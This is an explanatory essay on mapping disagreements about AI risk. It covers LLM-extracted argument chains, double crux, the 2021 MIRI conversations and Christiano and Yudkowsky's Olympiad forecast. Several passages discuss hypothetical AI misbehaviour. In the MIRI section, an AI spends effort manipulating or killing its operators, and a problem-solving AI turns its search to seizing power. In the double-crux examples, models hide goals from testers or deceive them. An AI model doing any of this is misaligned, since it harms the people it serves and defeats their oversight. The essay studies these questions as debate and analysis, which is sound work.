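Two doctoral students checked the extracted chains for 30 of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found arguments that the models had missed. By June 2026 the pipeline had improved, and both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries without reservation. They found nothing invented. However, the students compared the chains with AI-written summaries, not with the interviews. The second check also included no new summaries and did not cover the later steps, in which the models decided who contradicted whom.

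In those steps, the models can add claims that the speakers did not state. One pair, about jobs, matched Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. According to one of the four roots, Altman believes that disruption to the job market will correct itself, while Dalio believes that it will persist without deliberate policy. But the premise cited for Altman is only that AI will create new jobs that are hard to imagine today, and the models marked Dalio's premise as implicit. Two of the other roots also rest on implicit premises assigned to Dalio. These may be fair inferences, since Dalio did call for a serious plan, but part of this disagreement came from the models.

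Across the study, 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit. Koçak and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that their method picks up unstated values, but it also means that the models wrote a large share of the evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues add that a long adversarial collaboration among forecasters also found little conflict over values.

Outside readers may not notice when a reconstruction is wrong. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports that AI imitations of contributions to the BBC's *Question Time* were rated better than the real ones. A reconstructed chain of premises could likewise seem convincing because it is tidier than the speaker's own thinking.

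Even an accurate chain records only what someone said in public. Guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. They may understand the technology better or may not want to alarm customers and investors, and a transcript cannot show which explanation is right. Many guests are not AI researchers. One pair on existential risk sets the film director Alex Garland against the commentator Tucker Carlson, and it counts as much as a pair of specialists.

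The study cannot measure whether people changed their beliefs. The odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT, but the guests were also different. The 40 excluded pairs might be more informative, because in each pair one person had argued both sides. Some may have changed their minds between episodes, while others may have mixed views.

### From written arguments to probability networks

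Meyer's thesis presents AMTAIR, a system that turns written arguments into Bayesian networks. In the first stage, a language model rewrites a text in ArgDown, a notation that lists each claim above the claims that bear on it. The second stage adds probabilities, in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. Each node in the resulting network has a probability for every combination of values of the nodes that feed into it.

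*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's second chapter, illustrates such a network with wet grass. The probability of rain is 20%. The grass gets wet with a probability of 80% if there is only rain, 90% if only the sprinkler is on, and 1% if there is neither. Suppose the sprinkler never runs in the rain and runs half the time when it is dry. The probability of wet grass is then

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.524

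Rain accounts for 0.16 of the 0.524 probability of wet grass, so seeing wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to about 31% (0.16/0.524). The same calculation in a network about AI could show how much a serious accident should raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Meyer reports that AMTAIR extracted Carlsmith's argument successfully and reduced weeks of manual work to minutes. In the thesis's abstract, Meyer gives no accuracy figure and describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. Carlsmith's report is also an easy test because he states his premises and their probabilities. When an author gives no probabilities, a model has to estimate them, and readers might mistake the estimates for the author's views.

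Even a summary of Carlsmith's argument can contain errors. The second chapter lists six premises, starting with an 80% probability of transformative AI this century, which matches neither the content nor the probability of Carlsmith's first premise. The chapter also gives the overall risk as 5%, but its six probabilities multiply to 6.4%. A proper accuracy test would be to have several researchers correct the networks built from their own written arguments, and then count the missing claims, wrong links and altered probabilities.

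### Opponents who could correct the AI

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models in a study that involved both sides of a dispute. The two sides disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One camp had found that White Americans overestimated Black faces more than White ones when each made up a quarter of the display. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, explain that minorities stand out in perception and memory because they are relatively rare in society.

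The other camp suspected that the brightness of the pictures caused the pattern. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on white and black backgrounds and found that the pattern depended on the background. They got similar results with light and dark grey discs, which carry no social information.

In the collaboration, language models extracted and organised each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The human researchers refined these drafts into two experiments, which they preregistered. The experiments varied both which group was the minority in the display and which was the minority in the participants' own communities. This separates the two explanations, because if only brightness matters, the results should not depend on where the participants live.

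Participants overestimated minorities in the display even more when the same group was a minority in their own community. The two camps became closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses after seeing the results, though the new data probably contributed more to this change than the AI did. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so it is unclear whether the models improved the experiments or saved time.

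Members of both camps co-wrote the paper and could object if a model misstated their position, which the podcast guests could not do. The camps' dispute was also much easier to test, since researchers can show people more faces but cannot safely run an experiment to find out whether humanity would recover from a rogue superintelligence.

### A check by the speakers

Analysing recordings takes little effort, and it covers people who would never fill in a questionnaire. McLean interviewed 17 experts, while the podcast study drew on 364 guest appearances. Only the guests can confirm whether the chains describe what they believe, and asking them would not be difficult.

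Each guest would first privately write down their main reasons and their probability of catastrophe. They would then see the premises that the models had assigned to them, mixed with a few from other guests on the same side, and mark the ones they hold. The borrowed premises are included as a check, because people may accept any reasonable argument for their own conclusion. If LeCun accepted 90% of his own premises and 80% of another optimist's, the models would have captured the optimists' general case but not LeCun's reasons. Guests could also add any missing premises. If many added a view about how much risk is acceptable, the finding that values matter little would no longer hold.

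Testing whether the root disagreements are cruxes requires a separate question. LeCun would be asked what probability he would give if he became convinced that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, and Yampolskiy would be asked the same about a gradual arrival. If neither probability changed much, the speed of progress would not be a crux for either of them, even though the models traced four other contradictions back to it.

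## Double crux: the procedure and its record

In a double crux conversation, two people who disagree ask each other what would change their minds, rather than answering a researcher's questions separately. They look for a claim that would change both their minds.

Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. CFAR had taught it since at least 2015 when Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, published a description of it around the turn of 2017. Sabien thought that people in ordinary arguments waste a lot of effort guessing at the structure of their opponent's beliefs while hiding their own, so that the opponent won't know where to attack. Because each person knows their own reasons best, he thought they could save time by telling each other which arguments might change their minds.

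### Five steps

Sabien's version of the procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or one may be 60% confident of something and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. They define their terms, pick a specific test case and, where possible, discuss what to do instead of what to believe.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes separately, and then they compare lists. They can also search together by saying what would make them give up a claim.
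4. Check that it matters. Both imagine that the crux has been settled, first one way and then the other, and ask themselves whether their view of the main question would really change.
5. Repeat. They treat the crux as a new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, until they reach something they can research or test.

The second step can end a dispute by itself. The *Double Crux* chapter of CFAR's handbook retells a story from the CIA in the 1950s, in which Sherman Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but had in mind probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

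According to the handbook, the two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, such as "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if not, they shouldn't". They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, so a double crux can succeed without either person changing their mind on the main question.

Eli Tyre, another CFAR instructor, has probably taught the method more than anyone else and no longer endorses following the five steps in order. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* describes a version in which a facilitator restates the first person's point until that person agrees with the wording, then asks whether it is a crux for them. The facilitator then asks the second person whether they believe the point and whether it would be a crux for them too. Tyre illustrates this with Barbra, who opposes tea because she thinks it causes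 cancer, and Alex, who thinks it doesn't but would turn against tea if it did.

Real conversations are slower, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time is spent dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's way of thinking into the other's. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre adds that people usually find double cruxes by checking whether their partner's point is a crux for them, and less often by comparing lists.

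### What the method assumes

Sabien names four conditions for double crux. Participants must be able to think that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume good faith, which includes accepting that the same experiences might have led them to the other person's beliefs. They must believe that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. They must also be curious, at least about how the other person sees things.

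In *Musings on Double Crux*, Raemon (2017) gives a much longer list of skills, from noticing one's own defensiveness to letting the other person change their mind without losing face. People also have to trust that their partner has these skills. Tyre is less strict and thinks one skilled person can do much of the work alone, even with a defensive partner.

Tyre's ideal case is two people with strong gut feelings who have to make a decision together. Two managers deciding whether to release an AI model would fit this description. Many disputes in AI safety don't require a joint decision. A researcher who believes in mechanistic interpretability and one who doesn't can work on different things, so they have less reason to spend an afternoon finding out why they disagree.

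The method is harder to use in front of an audience. Tyre points out that a casual observer can mistake calling a claim a crux for endorsing it. If an employee of an AI company said "I would support a ban if models deceived their testers", some readers would take it as a call for a ban.

### A disagreement about warnings

Suppose F puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 13% and G puts it at 37%. After discussion, they find that both would put it at 5% if clear warnings come first and 45% if they don't. They define a clear warning as an incident in which an AI system does serious damage on its own initiative, while people still have time to respond. F thinks such warnings are 80% likely, and G thinks they are 20% likely.

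F: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13

G: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.37

The whole 24-point gap comes from F and G's different expectations about whether warnings will come. If they learned that warnings would come, both would move to 5%, and if they learned that none would come, both would move to 45%.

Nobody can answer that question today, so they repeat the procedure. Suppose they agree that the probability of warnings depends heavily on whether testers can catch models that other researchers have secretly trained to hide a goal. Both would put it at 90% if the testers succeed and 10% if they fail. F expects success and G expects failure. After the experiment, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 9% or both at 41%, depending on the result. They would then agree, though they would still be unsure whether warnings will come.

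This works so neatly because F and G share the same conditional probabilities. The table adds two other people F might have met instead of G, both of whom also give warnings a 20% probability.

| | F | G | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warnings come first | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if warnings come | 5% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 45% | 45% | 60% | 37.5% |
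| Total | 13% | 37% | 52% | 37% |

G2 starts 39 points above F. Settling the question of warnings would narrow that gap by 24 points, to 15, whatever the answer. F and G2 have found a real double crux, but they also have a second disagreement, perhaps about how well governments would respond to a warning.

G3 gives the same total as G, but G3's estimate would hardly change with warnings, so whether warnings come is a crux only for F. If they came, the gap between F and G3 would grow from 24 points to 30. If none came, F would end up more worried than G3. F could not tell G, G2 and G3 apart by asking only how likely warnings are, so it helps to ask for the conditional probabilities before concluding that there is a double crux.

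### Many small reasons

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people disagree, because beliefs about them usually rest on many considerations. Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. For example, Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI if Shulman won, but saw no reason why Shulman should think much worse of it if Lewis won. The question was something like a crux for Lewis, but might not have been one for Shulman.

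A belief can lack a crux when it rests on many small considerations. Suppose H starts from even odds and weighs ten considerations, each of which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.2. H arrives at about 86%, and dropping any one of the ten would lower this only to about 84%. J starts from the same odds but thinks each consideration divides them by 1.2, and so arrives at about 14%. No single consideration explains much of the gap between them.

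Tyre reasonably replies that it would be odd for ten unrelated considerations all to point one way for H and the other way for J. If J's ten leanings were independent coin tosses, they would all oppose H's only once in 1,024 times. More likely, the considerations have something in common, such as a general view of whether people fix dangerous technologies in time. Tyre calls this the "generating belief" and treats it as the real crux.

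The reply is weaker for smaller gaps. With ten coin tosses each, about one person in six would have at least seven considerations pointing towards catastrophe, which puts their probability of catastrophe at 67% or more. Another one in six would be at 33% or less. People from these two groups could disagree without any generating belief to find. Even where one exists, it may be too vague to test.

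People can also have cruxes that would change their minds only in combination. H, for example, would have to change sides on five of the ten considerations to come down to 50%. Sabien allows for such cases and advises people who find them to say so and continue however seems best. That is sensible advice, but following it means giving up the search for a single shared claim.

Lewis prefers the approach good philosophers use, in which each person offers their strongest considerations and the two discuss them in order of how much they might change someone's mind, moving on when a topic stops being productive. The considerations that matter to one person need not matter to the other. Sabien replied that this overlaps with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. Tyre sometimes uses a similar approach, with every consideration written down so that people don't keep jumping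 between them.

### Cruxes invented on the spot

Someone who has to name a crux may name a claim that sounds important but plays little part in their thinking. Pablo's entry on cruxes in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki links this to the older idea of a "true rejection". An objection is not a person's true rejection of a view if they would still reject the view once the objection was fully answered.

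The fourth step should catch false cruxes, but it relies on people predicting their own reactions. According to the handbook, someone may check a crux and find that they were wrong about it but that their main belief hasn't changed.

A claim can also pass the fourth step without explaining anything. One participant in a session Tyre ran had disagreed with a partner about whether advertising is bad on balance. Their double crux was how bad its bad effects are, which restated the dispute. Another reader of *The Basic Double Crux pattern* noted that a crux need not be the reason for a belief. Someone might think AI will seek power because they already expect a catastrophe. Proof that AI won't seek power might still change their mind, but it wouldn't explain why they expected a catastrophe in the first place.

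Lewis suggested testing whether people's confidence in a conclusion is consistent with their confidence in its crux. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI development should slow down, but says they would drop this view if they stopped believing that AI will seek power, which they consider only 60% likely. Since their conclusion depends on that claim, they can't consistently be more than 60% sure that development should slow down. Lewis offered to bet, at five to one, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who know the technique would fail this test. The test applies only to cruxes that would reverse a conclusion, so it doesn't apply to F's crux, which only changes a probability.

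Sabien thinks single cruxes are common because most people do not carefully weigh many pieces of evidence. In this account, people often hold a belief mainly for one reason and collect the others afterwards. That may well be true. Lewis concluded from it that, if careful thinkers rarely depend on one claim, finding a crux is a sign that someone has overrated that claim. Two people who both overrate the same claim could settle whether it is true, agree with each other and still be wrong.

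### When the search ends in philosophy

Sometimes two people disagree about what counts as good evidence. Suppose F trusts experiments on current models, while G thinks such experiments reveal little about much more capable systems. The test with hidden goals would then change F's mind but not G's, and they would have to discuss how anyone can learn about systems that don't exist yet.

Raemon describes debates that reach basic epistemology, where continuing often doesn't seem worth the effort. One possible example is the long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A reader of *Musings on Double Crux* twice tried the method on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare. They couldn't make it work, even though both participants were utilitarians.

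Other readers replied that reaching a philosophical disagreement is a success, because the two people can stop arguing about facts that wouldn't change either person's mind. This is a fair point if the aim is to map the disagreement rather than resolve it.

Tyre thinks few disputes really end in fundamental values or unexplainable intuitions. If G can't say why experiments on current models are unconvincing, a partner can describe many different experiments and ask which ones G would trust. The pattern in G's answers may reveal a rule that G could not have stated.

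People may also refuse to imagine that they are wrong. One commenter thought almost everyone does this with their deepest beliefs, and suggested replacing tea with AGI and cancer with existential risk in Tyre's example. Tyre agreed that imagining being wrong is hard, especially in a heated conversation, but thought practice and a partner's sincere curiosity help.

Another problem is that two people can spend hours examining their own beliefs when neither knows enough about the subject. A reader of the handbook had run into this with several people who practise the method. The reader compared them to people with no medical training who debate whether a surgeon is cutting a patient correctly, and who search their existing beliefs for a crux instead of opening a book on surgery.

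### The crux or the cooperation

People who meet Sabien's four conditions would probably have a good conversation without double crux. Lewis argues that the technique adds nothing once people have these virtues. Tyre partly agrees and considers habits such as paraphrasing and being specific more important than the framework, but also thinks that following a chain of double cruxes can be extremely powerful.

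Sabien replied that searching for cruxes is a way to produce those habits. In Sabien's experience, telling people to be open-minded had not worked well, but giving them a crux to look for made them behave that way. If so, the method could be useful even when nobody finds a double crux.

CFAR once tried to separate these effects. At one workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what good ones have in common. According to Sabien, the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told the other group to make their disagreements concrete, which Sabien recognised as a flaw in the comparison. Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific, so this difference alone might explain the result. The two halves also had different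 teachers, and Sabien gave no figures.

In the discussion of Lewis's essay, a CFAR staff member posted better numbers from CFAR's classes. Participants paired off, chose a disagreement and discussed it for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, 124 people rated how valuable the conversation had been, from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Number | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
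| Did not clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had more difficulty finding one | 38 | 7.08 |

About half (49%) found a double crux, more than Lewis's argument would suggest. Sabien had said the technique would be highly valuable if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and this result is within that range. But the participants judged for themselves whether they had found one, and some may have counted a claim like the one about advertising.

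Participants who found a double crux rated the conversation only half a point higher than those who didn't. Starting with an interesting disagreement made twice as much difference. Both results fit the idea that much of the benefit comes from a friendly, focused conversation, although a good conversation may also make it easier to find a crux. The ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind, because CFAR didn't ask participants about their beliefs before and after.

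### No controlled study

The handbook calls the method's success preliminary and says it "has yet to receive formal study". There still appears to be no published controlled study of double crux, on AI risk or any other topic. CFAR also does not seem to have published follow-up data on whether participants kept using the technique or kept any new beliefs. Such data would matter to Sabien, who would have supported double crux much less if most of the people who valued it had later found that the skill did not last.

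Another attempt to spread the method also ended without clear evidence. In January 2024, *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced a GPT-based chatbot that could facilitate conversations between two people on Slack or Discord. Its developers hoped users' feedback would help them judge its usefulness. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and left the code for others to use.

A fair trial would randomly assign pairs of researchers either to look for a double crux or, as Lewis recommends, to discuss their strongest considerations in order. Both groups would have the same time, ground rules and instruction to be specific. Everyone would give their probabilities, including conditional ones, before the conversation, straight afterwards and some months later. The later adversarial collaboration on AI risk measured cruxes with conditional forecasts, but across groups instead of within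 pairs.

Without such a trial, people can judge the method only by examples, and few are public. The best known is a conversation between Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier in front of an audience. Lewis read Constantin's summary and struggled to find a double crux in it. Two people who watched the conversation thought more highly of the process, but one of them noticed that the speakers could have changed each other's minds without coming near the points this observer considered relevant.

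Even a successful double crux maps the disagreement between only two people. The 2026 Summit published estimates from 59 leaders, who would form 1,711 pairs. At four hours per pair, covering them all would take almost 7,000 hours.

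## The 2021 conversations between MIRI researchers and their critics

In late 2021, MIRI published a series of long text conversations between its researchers and other people in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held the first two on 5 and 8 September, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Yudkowsky considers aligning advanced AI extremely difficult. Ngo agreed that this would be very hard for AI of unlimited ability, but hoped that less capable AI would do most of the work first. Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's Rob Bensinger took part later in the series.

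The participants typed their messages on Discord, a chat platform, in sessions of about 90 minutes, and spectators could comment during the breaks between sessions. Between conversations, Ngo summarised both sides in a shared document and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. MIRI published nearly everything, with light editing.

The conversations shared the aim of double crux but did not follow its procedure. Nobody listed their cruxes at the start or checked systematically whether the same claim was a crux for both people. After the first 90 minutes, Soares suggested they were close to a crux, namely whether an AI powerful enough to save the world would, by default, try to steer the future. He was curious whether Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed it was a crux, but asked them not to get side-tracked by answering. Ngo answered anyway that it was a crux for some ways of saving the world but not all, and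 Yudkowsky went on to something else.

Yudkowsky later noticed another drawback of the loose format. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo might be stuck, and Ngo had arrived with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's answers looked evasive. He thought the conversation might have gone better if both had stated their positions first.

### Could a safe AI do enough?

Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have AI that could destroy the world if they ran it with more computing power. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent this. His usual example was building tiny machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not plan to do this, but used it to show how powerful the act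 would have to be.

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, in which AI would make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing the tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux for him. Later in the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AI could save the world, and called this a "big ol' crux" of his own. The two had nearly found a double crux in the question of whether AI too weak to be dangerous could do enough to end the period of greatest risk.

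Ngo had several reasons to think that AI could become very good at research before it became dangerous:

- Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. An AI that matches Einstein at science should therefore be much easier to build than one that matches the best humans at taking over the world.
- People inherit little of their parents' knowledge through their genes and must learn it again, which favours flexible, goal-directed minds. AI training does not have this limitation.
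- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do some reasoning without pursuing goals of its own.
- An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory.

Yudkowsky compared this hope to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. The two skills have so much in common that training a system for one also produces the other. Likewise, he thought that AI able to solve hard scientific problems would probably have learned general ways of searching for actions that lead to a chosen result, and that these would work just as well for seizing power. Evolution rewarded better handaxes and better scheming, and the resulting brains could later build nuclear power stations, even though evolution had never rewarded anyone for building them.

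Ngo then imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations but does not carry them out. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing tiny machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

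The two sides agreed on more than these exchanges suggest. Yudkowsky thought it would plausibly be much easier to build an AI that proves theorems at a superhuman level without pursuing goals in the world. He also thought an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting might be less dangerous than one that plans experiments. But he knew of no pivotal act that used only those abilities. He said that if someone found one that required only proving theorems, it would become the obvious line of research.

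Ngo and Yudkowsky spent little time on the main question, which was what a safe AI could be used for. Ngo suggested two possibilities near the end of the second conversation. AI might monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without fearing a secret race. It might also produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky answered that governments would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuading leaders would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered one of the worst abilities to try to align.

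Ngo did not press the point because he felt less qualified to discuss geopolitics than how minds work, and because geopolitics was more sensitive to discuss in public. These reasons are understandable, but as a result the conversation focused on his area of expertise rather than on the claim that both men had called a crux. Soares could have asked each of them how much their overall estimate would change if monitoring turned out to be feasible.

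### Would there be time to study it?

The other crux was whether people would have years to study advanced AI before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky expected the period of roughly human-level AI to last less than five years, though he was not very sure. Ngo expected people to use such systems first to create great wealth and make scientific advances. Meanwhile, he expected the world to start taking AGI more seriously and developers to collect large amounts of data for rewarding AI when it follows instructions.

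Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the series, identifies these two questions as the main cruxes and credits Soares with raising them. According to the notes, Yudkowsky would have been surprised by a long safe period, but he knew of no single principle that ruled it out. For one to occur, several smaller things would have to turn out differently than he expected.

The note-taker also reconstructed Ngo's wider case for optimism, but had to read between the lines and was not sure of having understood it. In this reconstruction, AI would gradually take over more tasks, while the slow pace of learning in the real world would delay full AGI. During that time, clear cases of misaligned AI would alarm governments. The United States and China could then stop other countries from taking the lead, which Ngo thought would take about as much competence as banning chemical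 and biological weapons.

Waiting could settle this dispute, unlike the one over pivotal acts. But Ngo and Yudkowsky would first have to agree on when the safe period begins. For example, the five years may start much later if they are counted from the first AI that can do most office work than from the first AI that can hold a convincing conversation.

### Why the explanations stalled

Yudkowsky doubted that he could explain his main reasons in a conversation. He compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design. He thought they would have to work through many exercises to see why the next design must fail too, and he did not know which exercises to give them.

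Without those exercises, Yudkowsky fell back on arguing that people who don't know what proving theorems has in common with manipulating people will underestimate how closely the two abilities are linked, so Ngo should expect to be wrong in that direction. Ngo replied that there is an opposite bias, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind must both see and hear. Since both biases are plausible, neither shows who is right about AI.

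Near the end, Ngo made the more general criticism that Yudkowsky's claims about goal-seeking relied too heavily on a single abstract idea, as had his claims in the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson that AI would improve itself very rapidly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI had since improved a great deal without improving itself, but he also suggested that failing to grasp an abstraction might feel like this from the inside. Soares thought that Ngo's criticism probably contained an important part of the disagreement, and wanted Yudkowsky to restate it until Ngo was satisfied. Eli Tyre's version of double crux includes this kind of restatement at every step, but here the idea came up after more than six hours.

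The written summaries did more to clear up misunderstandings. Ngo first wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this sounded like giving up, and he objected to Ngo's next version too. They agreed two days later, when Ngo added "on our current trajectory". The added phrase makes the prediction conditional, so someone who believes it still has a reason to keep working.

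Yudkowsky also objected to how much weight the summaries gave to single ideas. When Ngo described goal-directed search as "the" core concept that people have trouble grasping, Yudkowsky corrected "the" to "a" and said that he had rarely talked about the idea until people began to dispute it. He asked readers not to call any one argument his "main" argument, because he says different things to people who are stuck on different points. If so, the time someone spends on a claim may reflect what their listener doubted rather than what their own conclusion depends on. Researchers who use language models to extract premises from recorded interviews could easily make the same mistake by treating the most discussed premises as the most important.

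### Would progress be gradual?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would change the world gradually. Christiano had proposed a test in an earlier essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. If progress is gradual, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year.

In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano mentions several ideas that bear on the dispute. One is that existing trends are a good guide to the future. Another is that progress tends to be continuous in crowded fields, because when many groups compete to build something valuable, one of them will usually sell a slightly worse version first. He also expected heavy investment in economically important uses of AI before any sudden explosion of progress.

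Yudkowsky had given some of his reasons for expecting a sharper change in his conversation with Ngo. One was that human intelligence became far more general than that of chimpanzees, although our ancestors faced much the same demands on the same savannah. He also thought that economic growth might give no warning, because new technology has to get past regulators. He said it was quite plausible that AI would be able to destroy the world before anyone could sell self-driving cars on the mass market.

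To find a test, Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included programmers of a certain ability earning $10 million a year, a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train, and the world economy doubling in four years. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and did not expect the $10 trillion model until after humanity had confronted the risk from misaligned AI. In two of the three examples, then, Yudkowsky had mainly misjudged what Christiano believed.

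Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about fast economic growth. Christiano offered a bet in which he gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10%, caused by automation, before 2045. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this condition required less growth than a doubling. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was so close to ending that four more years of growth were impossible, and winning then would be of little use to him. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that events would settle in time and no double crux they could test.

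### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for a question about mathematics and forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a contest in which school students have four and a half hours to solve three difficult problems on each of two days.

Christiano at first thought it was completely out of reach for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he put the chance at 8%. Gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 would count, provided the AI existed before the contest and worked within the same time limits as the students. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which would usually be the sixth. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%, and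 made no separate forecast for the hardest problem.

They did not bet money. Instead, Christiano proposed to measure "epistemic credit" in bits, by comparing the probabilities that the two men had given to what happened:

Gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano first recommended an adjustment of one bit in Yudkowsky's favor, which means that a person who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. He withdrew the advice when a reader objected that neither man had studied the question carefully.

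The two forecasts were also too similar for the outcome to provide much evidence on average. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits, so he would need about 20 independent questions of this kind to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano would have liked more questions, but the two had trouble finding even one.

Unusually, Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. The table shows his rough figures. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The last column follows from the other figures, because he gave gold an 8% chance and his current estimate must therefore equal 8% of the "gold" figure plus 92% of the "no gold" figure.

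| Christiano's probability | Before | After gold | After no gold (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% |

By these figures, a gold medal was a substantial crux for Christiano, though the absence of one would hardly have changed his view. Yudkowsky did not publish similar figures, so it is unclear whether the medal was a crux for him. Even Christiano thought the question mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few companies had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about progress in fields with heavy investment.

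### Gold in 2025

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Manifold's prediction market on the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45%. Christiano explained there how he would judge the result. He would count only complete solutions, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems.

That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result. The result won Yudkowsky his bit but did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

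Neither man seems to have published an account of what the gold medals showed, or of whether Christiano's probabilities moved as he had predicted. The closest thing is an explanation Christiano gave on Manifold before the contest, when gold already looked possible. He had competed at the Olympiad in 2008, and he thought his early pessimism was a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He also blamed selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and a forecast picked that way is more likely than most to be a mistake. But he admitted that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

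He had worried most about a traditional theorem prover narrowly winning gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, general language models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and reached a much higher threshold. His view of the field was therefore less accurate than the 8% alone suggests, although he was right that the hardest problems would take longer to solve.

The result is harder to interpret as evidence about gradual progress. Progress looks gradual in that Google's system had scored 28 points the year before, and OpenAI's Alexander Wei described a steady climb from problems that take top humans a few seconds to ones that take them 100 minutes. But median forecasts put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021 and in 2029 a year later, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues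 that the medals revealed little about progress in either direction, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then.

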